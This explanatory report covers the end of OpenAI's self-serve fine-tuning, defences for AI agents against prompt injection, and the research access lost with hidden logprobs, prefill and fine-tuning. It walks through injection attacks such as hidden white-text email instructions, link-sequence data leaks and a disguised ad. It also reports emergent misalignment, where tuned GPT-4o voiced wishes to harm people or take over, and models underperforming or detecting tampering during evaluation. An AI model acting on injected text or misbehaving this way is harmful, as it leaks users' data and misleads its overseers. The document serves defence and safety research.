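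OpenAI gave a commercial and technical reason for ending self-serve fine-tuning. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) reports that OpenAI told developers by email that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones. Prompting had become cheaper and faster, so OpenAI was seeing "fewer use cases that require fine-tuning." The notice OpenAI added to *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* on 8 May doesn't give a safety reason either.

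Some customers suspected that cost played a part. In the thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, one wondered whether OpenAI was trying to save money, and in another thread someone guessed that it lacked spare computing power. Labunets and colleagues had argued a year earlier that fine-tuning is expensive to offer, more so than ordinary access to a model. None of this shows that OpenAI had a second motive.

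The closure will still improve safety, but less than it might seem. A customer in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* noted that supervised fine-tuning was available only for the GPT-4.1 models and reinforcement fine-tuning only for o4-mini. These models all date from April 2025, so an attacker who removed their refusals would have had a model far behind OpenAI's current ones. OpenAI had already avoided the larger risk by not opening its newer models to self-serve fine-tuning.

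### What other companies offer

Google and Anthropic had not followed OpenAI by May 2026. Sawers reported that businesses could still tune Gemini through Google's Vertex AI and Claude through Amazon's Bedrock, two cloud platforms aimed at large customers. Anthropic's offer appears more limited, because the service that Labunets and colleagues compared was for Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024. That service also had the highest minimum learning rate of those they listed, 0.1, which would have made their attack difficult.

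Microsoft is keeping OpenAI's older models available for longer than OpenAI is. In February, it announced that current customers could keep fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini until at least the end of September (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). Tuned versions of these two models, which hundreds of customers had used, would run until 31 March 2027, and tuned GPT-4.1 models would run for a year after training ends. New customers had to sign up to tune the two GPT-4o models by 31 March 2026, five weeks before OpenAI announced that it was closing fine-tuning.

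Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, launched a training service called Tinker in October 2025. Tinker gives developers detailed control over how they train open-weight models. Limits on it would protect very little because those base models are already public.

| Company | What customers can tune | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Older OpenAI models | Active existing customers, until 6 January 2027 |
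| Microsoft | Older OpenAI models | Cloud customers, with earlier cut-offs for GPT-4o |
| Google | Gemini, through Vertex AI | Business customers, as of May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude, through Amazon Bedrock | Business customers, as of May 2026 |
| Thinking Machines | Open-weight models, through Tinker | Developers |

A business that leaves OpenAI can take its training examples but not the tuned model, because OpenAI never released the weights. The business has to fine-tune another company's model and test the result from the beginning.

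### How well do prompting and retrieval replace it?

OpenAI used to argue strongly for fine-tuning. In a 2025 guide for businesses, which Sawers quotes, it compared an ordinary GPT model to an off-the-rack suit and fine-tuning to having a suit tailored.

OpenAI reported that the job site Indeed cut its prompt tokens by 80% by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain why a job suited a particular person. This helped Indeed go from less than one million messages a month to about 20 million. A newer base model may need fewer instructions or cost less per token, but repeating instructions in millions of short messages still adds a noticeable cost.

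Prompting replaces fine-tuning best for making a model follow a format, since structured output can now enforce one. Retrieval, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, is a good substitute for supplying facts. It may well be better than fine-tuning for facts that change, because a shop can update a page about delivery charges without retraining the model. Rinat Abdullin, an AI consultant quoted by Sawers, says that fine-tuning works but costs too much and takes too long compared with good prompts, tools and quality control. He thinks some kinds of retrieval are becoming less popular for the same reasons.

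Tone and character seem harder to replace. In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a customer who had tuned GPT-4.1 to play a character said prompting and retrieval weren't enough to give it a consistent personality. Another worried about losing accuracy in a specialised profession. These are individual complaints, and they and OpenAI's claim that prompting is now good enough are equally hard to check without measuring prompted and fine-tuned models on the same tasks.

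Sawers also quotes Laurie Voss of the AI company Arize, who thinks the market has split. A few companies with their own research teams are training models more than ever, while most developers now improve the prompts and tools around a model instead. If Voss is right, the closure mainly hurts businesses in between, which had useful training examples but no team or hardware to train a model themselves.

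They also had less time to adapt than some expected. One customer in the thread on the wind-down predicted six months' notice before GPT-4.1 shut down, the minimum OpenAI normally promises under its policy for generally available models, but OpenAI gave three. It advises customers to run typical requests through the old and new models and compare the answers, speed and cost before they switch. However, it had scheduled its own platform for such tests to shut down on 30 November, six weeks before the tuned models were due to shut down.

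## How far do narrow tool definitions protect an agent?

Most of the restrictions described so far make it harder to get harmful text out of a model. A narrow tool definition instead limits the damage an attacker can do after deceiving the model. This matters most for agents, which often read web pages, files and messages written by strangers. No leading model resists every prompt injection. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) cites a large red-teaming exercise in which attacks succeeded against every leading model tested.

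### From request to action

When the shop's assistant looks up an order, the model only writes the name of a tool and its arguments. Nothing happens until ordinary software reads this text, checks it and runs the matching function. The software also holds the password for the mailbox or bank account, so the model never needs to see it.

Suppose Maya has an email assistant with a "reply" tool whose only argument is the text of the reply. When the model calls the tool, the software checks that the call contains only text, takes the recipient's address from the message Maya has open, and sends the reply. A hidden instruction in that message might tell the model to write to a different address, but the model can't do that with this tool because it has no field for an address.

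The check works even when an attacker has deceived the model, because the software compares the call with fixed rules instead of looking for instructions in the message. Nothing the attacker writes in an email changes those rules.

*Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) tested three models and found that telling a model which tools it may use is much weaker than enforcing the limit in software. With no restriction, the rate of unauthorised tool calls ranged from 48.5% to 68.5%. A prompt that listed the permitted tools and prohibited the rest still let through up to 37% of adversarial attempts. Software outside the model that hid the forbidden tools and checked every call reduced the rate to zero, as expected, since this kind of enforcement doesn't depend on the model.

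A narrow tool definition can still enforce a bad rule. For example, if an agent's "reply" tool writes to everyone on a message, the sender can choose the recipients by copying them in.

### One malicious email, three tools

A supplier messages Maya to ask when to deliver an order, and she tells the assistant to answer. The message also contains instructions for the assistant, in white text on a white background, to find the prices that rival suppliers have quoted and send them to an outside address.

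Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) analyse an assistant much like Maya's in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They consider an attacker who may want to steal data, send messages in the victim's name, or delete messages the victim needs to see. A developer can rule out deletion by not providing a tool for it. Whether the attacker can do the other two depends on how the assistant can write.

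| Tool | What the attacker can still achieve | What Maya loses |
|---|---|---|
| Send any text to any address | Get the quotes sent anywhere, or write to Maya's colleagues in her name | Nothing |
| Reply in the current thread | Get the quotes in the reply if the attacker is in the thread, and otherwise mislead the people who are | Starting new conversations, forwarding, and bringing in a colleague |
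| Save a draft | Put false statements or concealed data in a draft that Maya may send | Replies while she is away |

The assistant can still leak the rival quotes through the reply tool, because the malicious message came from the supplier's account and a reply goes to the attacker. The tool does help if the instruction came from someone outside the thread, such as the author of a newsletter the assistant found while searching the mailbox. It also stops the assistant from asking someone in the accounts department to approve a payment.

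A draft stays in the mailbox until Maya sends it, so every email needs her approval. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think a vigilant user would stop many attacks this way, but might miss data encoded in invisible characters. They also note that reviewing a message is much harder through a voice assistant than on a desktop computer.

### Least privilege

The reply tool would have been safe in this case if the assistant could not have read the rival quotes. In computer security, the rule of least privilege is that a program should have only the access its task requires. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) traces this rule to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, along with the rule that software should check permission each time a program acts.

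*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies least privilege at five levels. Maya's assistant should see only the tools it may need, so it has no payment tool. It should call a tool only when the current step requires it. The arguments it can pass should be restricted, so that a reply, for example, can go only to the supplier. Tools should return only the data it needs, so the delivery lookup gives a date and not the whole order book. If the assistant passes part of the job to another agent, that agent should get only the access its part requires.

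Under these limits the assistant can read one thread and one delivery date, and the attacker learns almost nothing new. But Maya can no longer ask for an answer based on her recent emails, which is one of the main reasons to have such an assistant.

Some recent systems generate new limits for each request so that nobody has to write them by hand. In *ToolFence* (2026), a separate model sees the user's request and the tool definitions but never the untrusted text. It drafts a rule for each tool call, including how many times the agent may make the call. For each argument, the rule either sets the value in advance, takes it from a named field in another tool's result, or leaves it to the agent. For Maya's request, the recipient would come from the message's sender field, and the agent would be free to write the text.

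These generated limits depend on the request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a request may be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may ask for broader access than the user intended. It also recommends measuring wrongly refused actions and the burden on users, as well as the attacks prevented.

### Plans made before reading

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that untrusted text must not be able to trigger a harmful action once an agent has read it. They describe six designs based on this principle.

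The strictest is the action selector, in which the model chooses from a list of ready-made actions and never sees their results. Maya's assistant could translate her request into "send the delivery date for this order" without reading the email. The hidden text would have no effect, but the assistant could handle only requests that its developer had foreseen.

A more flexible design is plan-then-execute, in which the model lists its steps before it reads anything untrusted: open the message, look up the delivery, write the reply and send it. The hidden instruction can't add a search for quotes, though it can still influence the wording of the reply. If the plan already includes a mailbox search, the attacker may be able to change what the assistant searches for.

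A fixed plan also requires a request that specifies what to do. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this matters with ten defences, using a program that adapts its injections to each defence. It separates three kinds of request: those that specify everything, those such as "pay the bill in this file", where the file supplies the details, and those such as "do everything on my to-do list", where outside text supplies the actions.

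Even standard, non-adaptive attacks on an undefended GPT-4o mini succeeded 87.5% of the time on to-do requests, compared with 43.3% and 63.9% on the other two types. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, three systems that limit an agent's actions, kept attack success at or below 11% for every type. But on many to-do requests, Progent and DRIFT allowed only tools that read data. If Maya's list said "pay the rent", the agent could read the list but couldn't pay the rent.

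### Typed fields

Another way to protect the acting model is to keep the email's text away from it. A second model, with no tools, reads the supplier's message and fills in a form with an order number and a choice among "delivery date", "price" and "other". The acting model sees only the form, and by the bit calculation given earlier, the form's fields are too small to hold a useful instruction.

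The attacker can still make the second model enter the wrong order number. Maya also loses any information that the form has no field for, such as a warning from the supplier that its lorry can't use the back entrance.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the general version the dual LLM pattern, after a proposal by Simon Willison. When the acting model has to pass on free text, ordinary software stores the text under a label. The model can then tell the software to put the labeled text in the reply without seeing the text itself. In a simpler version, map-reduce, a separate model reads each document. If Maya wants this month's invoices sent to accounts, one model per file checks whether that file is an invoice. A malicious file can cause its model to misclassify it as an invoice, but can't affect how the assistant treats the other files.

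The model that reads the message can still write a false or malicious reply. It can also reveal anything private it has seen, so it should receive only the message and not the rest of the mailbox. Context minimisation, another of the six designs, protects against the user's prompt by deleting it before the model answers.

### Tracking where data came from

A reply tool has no way to check whether the text it sends contains a delivery date or a rival's prices. Information-flow control adds this check by labelling data and carrying the labels along as the agent works. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, explain how this works for tool calls.

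One label records whether data is trusted. Anything derived partly from untrusted data becomes untrusted. Another label lists who may read the data. When the agent combines two pieces, only people on both lists may read the result:

readers(reply) = readers(message) ∩ readers(source)

Suppose Maya and the supplier are allowed to read the message, while Maya and the finance team are allowed to read the rival quotes. Only Maya is allowed to read both, so the software blocks a reply to the supplier that draws on the message and the quotes. The supplier is also allowed to read the delivery schedule, so a reply based on the schedule can be sent.

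The software allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the agent chose it without relying on untrusted data. A tool may send data out if it meets the same condition or if every recipient is allowed to read the data. These guarantees depend on correct labels and policies. Somebody has to decide who may read each file and message, and few mailboxes include this information.

### CaMeL

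CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), combines most of these ideas. Its planning model sees the user's request but none of the untrusted data, and writes a computer program for the whole task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this code-then-execute. For Maya's request, the program might be:

1. Fetch the supplier's message and store it.
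2. Have a second model, with no tools, extract the order number.
3. Look up the delivery date for that order.
4. Put the date in a sentence and send it to the supplier.

Other software runs the program, records where each value came from and checks the security policies before every tool call. The hidden text never reaches the planning model, so it can't add a step, but it might still make the second model return another customer's order number, so the supplier would get the wrong delivery date. A policy on who may read that date could stop the fourth step.

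Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack accounts. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL originally eliminated nearly all attacks while completing a comparable share of tasks. In later tests, CaMeL was still secure but interfered more with ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system of the same name, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL. That version completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw and Progent each completed 59.

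Ma and colleagues also found CaMeL the most effective of their ten defences overall, but it caused the largest loss of completed tasks on four of five models. Differences in set-up may explain part of the gap between these results and the original ones. CaMeL's planner writes code to handle the output of tools it hasn't run yet, so it needs the format of that output in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this information to every tool description before CaMeL worked reasonably well.

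### How much usefulness does the protection cost?

Some systems reduce task completion less than CaMeL does. The losses below are percentage-point drops in the share of AgentDojo tasks completed. They come from tests by Ma and colleagues, several of whom also developed ROPE.

| System | How it limits the agent | Loss of completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | Rules on tool calls, which it updates during the task | Up to 7 points |
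| ROPE | Sensitive arguments must trace back to the user | Up to 7 points |
| DRIFT | A plan and rules, with a model judging conflicts | 18 points on GPT-4o mini, 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5 |

Content filters can also keep agents from completing their tasks. PIGuard, which removes text that looks like an injection, reduced completed tasks by a quarter to a half on every model. It stopped all the standard attacks on GPT-4o mini, but adaptive attacks on that model succeeded 28.0% of the time, compared with 7.7% against Progent.

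CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less for stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks that several agents share. Completion rates fell by 21.6 points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the agent had committed to a program before seeing the data, so the program couldn't add a step when a lookup showed that the task needed one. Sometimes an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, and the program continued without correcting the error.

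Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, argue that counting completed tasks exaggerates the cost. Earlier systems of this kind completed up to 30% fewer AgentDojo tasks than undefended agents, but the undefended agents acted without asking anyone. Real products often ask the user to approve consequential actions. The researchers therefore also counted approvals, with these results for OpenAI's o3-mini:

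| Agent | Tasks completed with no approval | Approvals over all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| FIDES, which tracks data | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| PRUDENTIA, which also plans around the policies | 59.1% | About 17 |

This seems the fairer comparison for an assistant like Maya's, since the realistic alternative to a tightly controlled sending tool is a draft that she has to check. People may also review each approval request more carefully when they get fewer of them, because those who see too many start approving them without thinking.

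PRUDENTIA requires fewer approvals partly because the user can approve data instead of actions. If an email lists ten tasks, Maya can approve the email once instead of approving ten tool calls. But if the email also contains a hidden eleventh task, her approval covers that too. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people review what they approve, and leave the design of the approval screen to future work.

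On a second benchmark, WASP, PRUDENTIA stopped every attack and completed at least as many tasks as an undefended agent, without any approvals. The ordinary tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post, are close to a best case for this kind of defence because neither requires the agent to act on what a stranger wrote.

The extra models also cost money. *SPIDES* (2026), which applies information-flow control to web browsing, cost an estimated $0.37 to $1.42 per task, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 for an undefended agent.

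### Web tools that open only known addresses

An email assistant that can open web pages can also leak data through the addresses it visits. This risk prompted Anthropic's October rule for managed agents. According to an earlier version of *Web fetch tool*, Anthropic's documentation for its API tool, Claude can fetch only addresses that have already appeared in a user's message, a search result, an earlier page or the output of the customer's own tools.

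The rule works because an attacker who doesn't know Maya's secrets can't prepare an address that contains them. Anthropic still warns of "residual risk" and suggests that worried developers turn the tool off, limit the number of fetches or restrict it to safe sites.

Willison (2026) described how Ayush Paul had found a gap in the version of the tool in Claude's chat product. Claude could follow links on pages it had already opened, so a malicious site could offer many links and work out private data from the sequence Claude followed, even though each address was permitted. Paul obtained a user's name, home city and employer this way. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and stopped the tool from following links on pages it had fetched. The fix also prevents Claude from opening a useful link in an article unless it gets the address some other way.

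According to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), an agent can open an address automatically only if a separate crawler has already recorded that exact address on the open web. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, so a match shows that the address is public. If there is no match, the system tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning.

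A list of trusted sites would be simpler, but some trusted sites redirect visitors elsewhere, and a strict list would produce so many warnings that people would stop reading them. OpenAI's check can also produce too many warnings, though fewer than a strict list would. According to an OpenAI help page, it asks users to confirm every link to sites whose owners have asked OpenAI not to catalogue them.

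OpenAI claims only that the check prevents an agent from quietly leaking user data through the address itself. The page may still contain false information or malicious instructions. The July attack also suggests that an agent's choice among several public addresses could reveal information, even if no address contains private data.

### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI offers a much broader restriction, Lockdown Mode, to people who are likely targets. It announced the mode in February 2026 for organisations such as businesses and universities (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026) and began extending it to personal accounts in June. The mode is optional, and OpenAI says most users don't need it.

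With Lockdown Mode on, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, so it sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. The setting turns off agent mode and deep research, which produces long reports from many sources. It also prevents ChatGPT from downloading files and code written in its Canvas editor from using the network. Users can still upload files and generate images.

With the restriction on, search results may be out of date or missing, and according to OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, shopping agents and the finance feature don't work. A user who needs a blocked feature can switch the restriction off for a single chat.

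In organisations with managed accounts, Lockdown Mode does not automatically disable connected apps. Administrators choose which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises against any action that writes data where an outsider might see it, and rates reading from a trusted app as a lower risk. By that standard, Maya's draft tool would be safer than her reply tool, because only she can see a draft.

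OpenAI says the setting should substantially reduce data theft through prompt injection, but doesn't guarantee to prevent it. Data may still leak through permitted apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques. An instruction hidden in an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong. OpenAI hasn't published attack success rates with the setting on and off.

### Harmless tools in combination

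An agent that can both search Maya's mailbox and reply in a thread can send one supplier a rival's prices, even though neither tool could do this alone. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. A developer therefore has to assess the whole set of tools together, and reassess it whenever someone adds one.

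A fixed plan doesn't remove this problem. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a computer assistant that commits to using only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. A prompt injection could still make it find sensitive files and put them on a public network drive. The attacker would only need to change the commands' arguments, because both commands are already in the plan.

Agents that are safe on their own can also become unsafe when they work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the database, which contained a malicious instruction. A second included the summary in a request to the third, which treated the whole request as trusted and sent the applicants' details to the attacker as well as to the colleague.

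Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each request separate fields for instructions and data, and the software rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. They tested it on a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents:

| Model | Attack success, no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
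| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average, with a fifth model | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Protecting each agent separately stopped almost all of these attacks, so the remaining gap was small in practice. But the attacks didn't adapt to the defence, and an attacker who knew about the gap could target it. On AssetOpsBench, closing the gap lowered the share of tasks completed by another 3.2 points on average. The researchers also acknowledge that CaMeL's software can miss a dependency when untrusted data determines which part of a program runs.

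### One general tool can undo the narrow ones

Suppose the shop's developer gives Maya's assistant a command line alongside the narrow reply tool, so that it can tidy her files. If the command line has network access, the assistant can use it to send the quotes anywhere, despite the limits on the reply tool. Asking Maya to approve each command wouldn't help much, because most people can't tell what a command does. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that even a short list of permitted commands may let an attacker run arbitrary code if the software doesn't check the arguments properly.

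For a command line, it is more practical to limit the environment it runs in. A developer can run it in a sandbox, which isolates it and provides only the files and connections it needs. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has its own settings for permitted sites, and Lockdown Mode doesn't affect its network access. OpenAI labels that access "Elevated Risk".

Agents that operate a computer through its screen have the same problem with an even simpler tool. A click at the same position might open a message, delete it or approve a payment, depending on what is on the screen. A rule about the tool's arguments can't distinguish these actions, because the arguments are only coordinates.

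Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to computer-use agents. The planning model never sees the screen, so it has to write a program with branches for whatever might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice. The programs averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with about five for AgentDojo tasks. The system retained up to 57% of the performance of an undefended Claude agent, counting a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. On the first attempt, it completed 28% of the same tasks.

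Hidden text couldn't add new actions to these programs, but an attacker could still choose which branch they took. The researchers disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice. The agent's plan included dismissing such notices, so it clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. The researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's code and asking a second model to check each click, but some versions of the attack got past both checks. Making the checks stricter blocked more legitimate clicks.

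## What do researchers and outside evaluators lose?

Most researchers who study a closed model use the same API as its customers. When a provider removes a feature to hinder attackers, it also ends the research that depended on it. Sometimes another method works nearly as well, but in other cases only the provider can then answer certain questions about the model.

### Methods and the access they need

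| What researchers want to find out | Feature they need | What they can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy | Logprobs | Ask for a stated confidence, or repeat the question many times |
| Whether it has memorised a text | Logprobs for text the caller supplies | Sample replies and look for the text |
| Whether training has hidden an ability | Fine-tuning | Try different prompts |
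| Whether it would continue misbehaviour already under way | Prefill | Invent complete earlier replies |
| Whether its written reasoning reflects how it reached an answer | Raw reasoning traces | Read summaries |

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Researchers have often read that confidence from logprobs. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) tested a replacement. Models judged texts, for example by deciding whether a summary was faithful to its source, and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. Hsiao also warned each model that it had been overconfident before, and told it to argue for both verdicts before choosing one. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, these two additions cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 9.1 to 3.3 percentage points. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the gap fell only from 13.1 to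 11.2.

So calibration research can continue without logprobs, at least for this kind of task. On OpenAI's GPT-5 models, stated confidence even held up better than a logprob method when the judgement was subjective. But Hsiao could compare the two only on OpenAI's models, because Claude has never returned logprobs and Google has withdrawn them from Gemini. Outsiders therefore can't check whether Claude's stated confidence matches its underlying probabilities.

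Memorisation studies have no equally good substitute. The chance that a model reproduces a passage word for word is

P(passage) = p(1) × p(2) × … × p(n)

where p(i) is the probability of the passage's i-th token, given everything before it. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 90%, the model will reproduce the passage about once in 200 attempts. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) calculates such probabilities directly from the logits, without generating any replies. It tests 200 books, all on models that anyone can download.

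To do the same with a closed model, a researcher would need logprobs for text they supply, and OpenAI's echo setting provided these until 2023. A novel of 100,000 tokens contains 2,000 passages of 50 tokens. If one attempt in 200 succeeded, a publisher without these logprobs would need about 400,000 replies to expect one success per passage.

Hidden reasoning makes it hard to test whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones. Suppose a researcher adds a note to an exam question hinting that the answer is C, and the model switches its answer to C. If the full trace never mentions the note, it has left out something that influenced the answer. If the researcher can see only a summary, the full trace may have mentioned the note and the summary omitted it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add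 that traces help evaluators tell a model that can't do a dangerous task from one that is refusing or underperforming.

### Emergent misalignment

Refusal training can hide a model's knowledge without removing it, which is why fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on a few harmful examples could bring that knowledge back. For this reason, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) recommend in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors use fine-tuning to search for dormant abilities before somebody else brings them out.

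Fine-tuning has also revealed behaviour that nobody was looking for. In 2025, Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning API to train GPT-4o on code with security flaws. The tuned model then sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world when asked questions unrelated to code, although the training examples mentioned neither. They called this emergent misalignment. It appeared in 20% of replies to eight questions they had selected as interesting, and in 6% of replies to 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

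In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, and counted only the difference between the two, since any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. For GPT-4o, misalignment was 13 percentage points higher in the copy trained on insecure code on their main test, and 23 points higher on a test of deception.

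The researchers also found ways to avoid most of the misalignment. They saved a copy of each affected open model every five training steps and found that the models had learned 93% of the coding task, on average, before the misalignment appeared. Stopping training early therefore prevented it with little loss of task performance. They had no access to intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so they used a much lower learning rate, which removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the task performance. Google introduced a minimum learning rate to hinder searches for prompt injections, and a similar minimum could rule out this remedy.

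Once OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service in January, nobody will be able to repeat the GPT-4o experiment through its API. Only OpenAI and those it gives access can now test whether GPT-6 would react in the same way to fine-tuning on insecure code.

### Prefill awareness

Alignment researchers often want to know whether a model would continue misbehaving once it had started. Waiting for a model to misbehave on its own could take a very long time, so they write the beginning themselves and see how the model continues. This method assumes that the model treats the inserted text as its own.

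Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. Four of the six researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. The team took 1,527 harmless either-or questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters, and kept those that a model answered the same way in seven different wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice into the model's reasoning, the first 25 words or so of its answer, or a complete earlier reply, and asked the model whether any of the text had come from someone else.

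Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never wrongly disowned its own text. The researchers combine the two results into one score:

balanced accuracy = (share of insertions detected + share of genuine text accepted) / 2

At best this gives (35% + 100%) / 2, or about 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. With stronger prompting, the model detected 95% of insertions in its reasoning. It also often returned to its usual preference without reporting anything wrong, so a tester who only asks about tampering will miss some of the effect.

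In a more realistic test, the inserted text showed an assistant taking seriously misaligned actions, and Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of those transcripts. The researchers had no examples of the model misbehaving by itself to compare with, so it may have been disowning bad behaviour regardless of who wrote it. But if it does recognise that the text was inserted, its good conduct afterwards is weak evidence of what it would do after misbehaving for real, and a developer could overestimate how safe it is.

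Prefill is still useful to researchers even though models are starting to detect it, because some of the problem can be fixed. Opus 4.5 partly relied on clues such as hidden formatting tags that the testing software had left in the text, and copying a model's own style made detection less frequent. When the researchers just asked models to continue an altered conversation, the models almost never objected. Researchers also need prefill to measure how well models detect it.

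Wang and colleagues could include only models whose APIs still accepted prefill, which lets the caller write the start of the model's reply. They found 22 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and eight of those had enough stable preferences to study. For closed models that didn't accept prefilled reasoning, they put an imitation reasoning block in the visible reply, which they admit isn't the same. On Anthropic's newer models, outsiders can now run only the test that uses a complete earlier reply, while Anthropic's own auditor can still use prefill.

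### Logits as an audit tool

The leak that exposed a model's width can also show customers when a provider has changed the model. Finlayson and colleagues proposed monitoring both the logits for a fixed prompt and the pattern that the model's last layer imposes on logits.

| Logits for a fixed prompt | Pattern linking the logits | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No update |
| Changed | Same | A new hidden prompt, or training that left the last layer alone |
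| Changed | Changed | Full fine-tuning |

The pattern is also a signature. If a company sold access to somebody else's model under its own name, an auditor could compare the two models' signatures, although a little extra training would disguise the copy. The team suggested that providers could keep this access to build trust with customers.

A cheaper method needs only a short list of logprobs. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent models the single letter "x", again and again, and asked for one token in reply. Logprobs vary slightly between identical requests, so the team averaged them over two periods and measured the difference:

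S = (1/n) Σ |a(i) − b(i)|

Here a(i) and b(i) are the average logprobs of token i in the earlier and later periods, and n is the number of tokens observed. To see whether a given S could be due to chance, the researchers shuffled the requests between the periods many times and checked how often the shuffled data gave a larger S. On small open models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

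| Method | Accuracy score (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing) | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprobs for one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Statistical comparison of written replies | 0.670 | $146 |

Outsiders can still monitor a model for changes when its logprobs are hidden, but it costs more. Testing one model with algebra questions costs $332 a year, which an institute can afford. But Chauvin's team watched 189 model endpoints hourly for more than four months, and a year of that would cost about $26 with logprobs and nearly $63,000 with algebra questions. The algebra test also missed small changes that the logprobs revealed.

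One study used logprobs, the log probabilities a model assigns to tokens, to check whether deployed models had changed. It found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models run by hosting companies, and none on the 19 endpoints that OpenAI ran itself. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and no company confirmed a change. Two companies the researchers contacted didn't reply, and two others declined to give details. In the researchers' survey of OpenRouter, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach returned logprobs.

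Unannounced changes already happen. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists obstacles evaluators meet in practice, including providers that switch to weaker versions when their servers are overloaded, and mid-test updates that invalidate earlier results. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic apologised for safeguards in Claude Fable 5 that had altered replies to suspected distillation requests without notice. Researchers objected that this could distort their evaluations, and Anthropic said it would instead send such requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and make the switch visible. Monitoring the model by sending it the letter "x" every hour would probably not have caught this, because the safeguards acted only on suspicious requests.

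Even an announced change can make a study impossible to repeat. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that the provider withdrew four of the eight model variants studied a month after the measurements. The paper concludes that nobody can now run the study as specified.

### Is testing from outside enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that even a generous API doesn't give auditors enough access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send prompts and read the replies. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities. White-box access includes the weights, the model's internal state and the ability to fine-tune it. An auditor may also need "outside-the-box" access to information such as the training data and the company's own test results.

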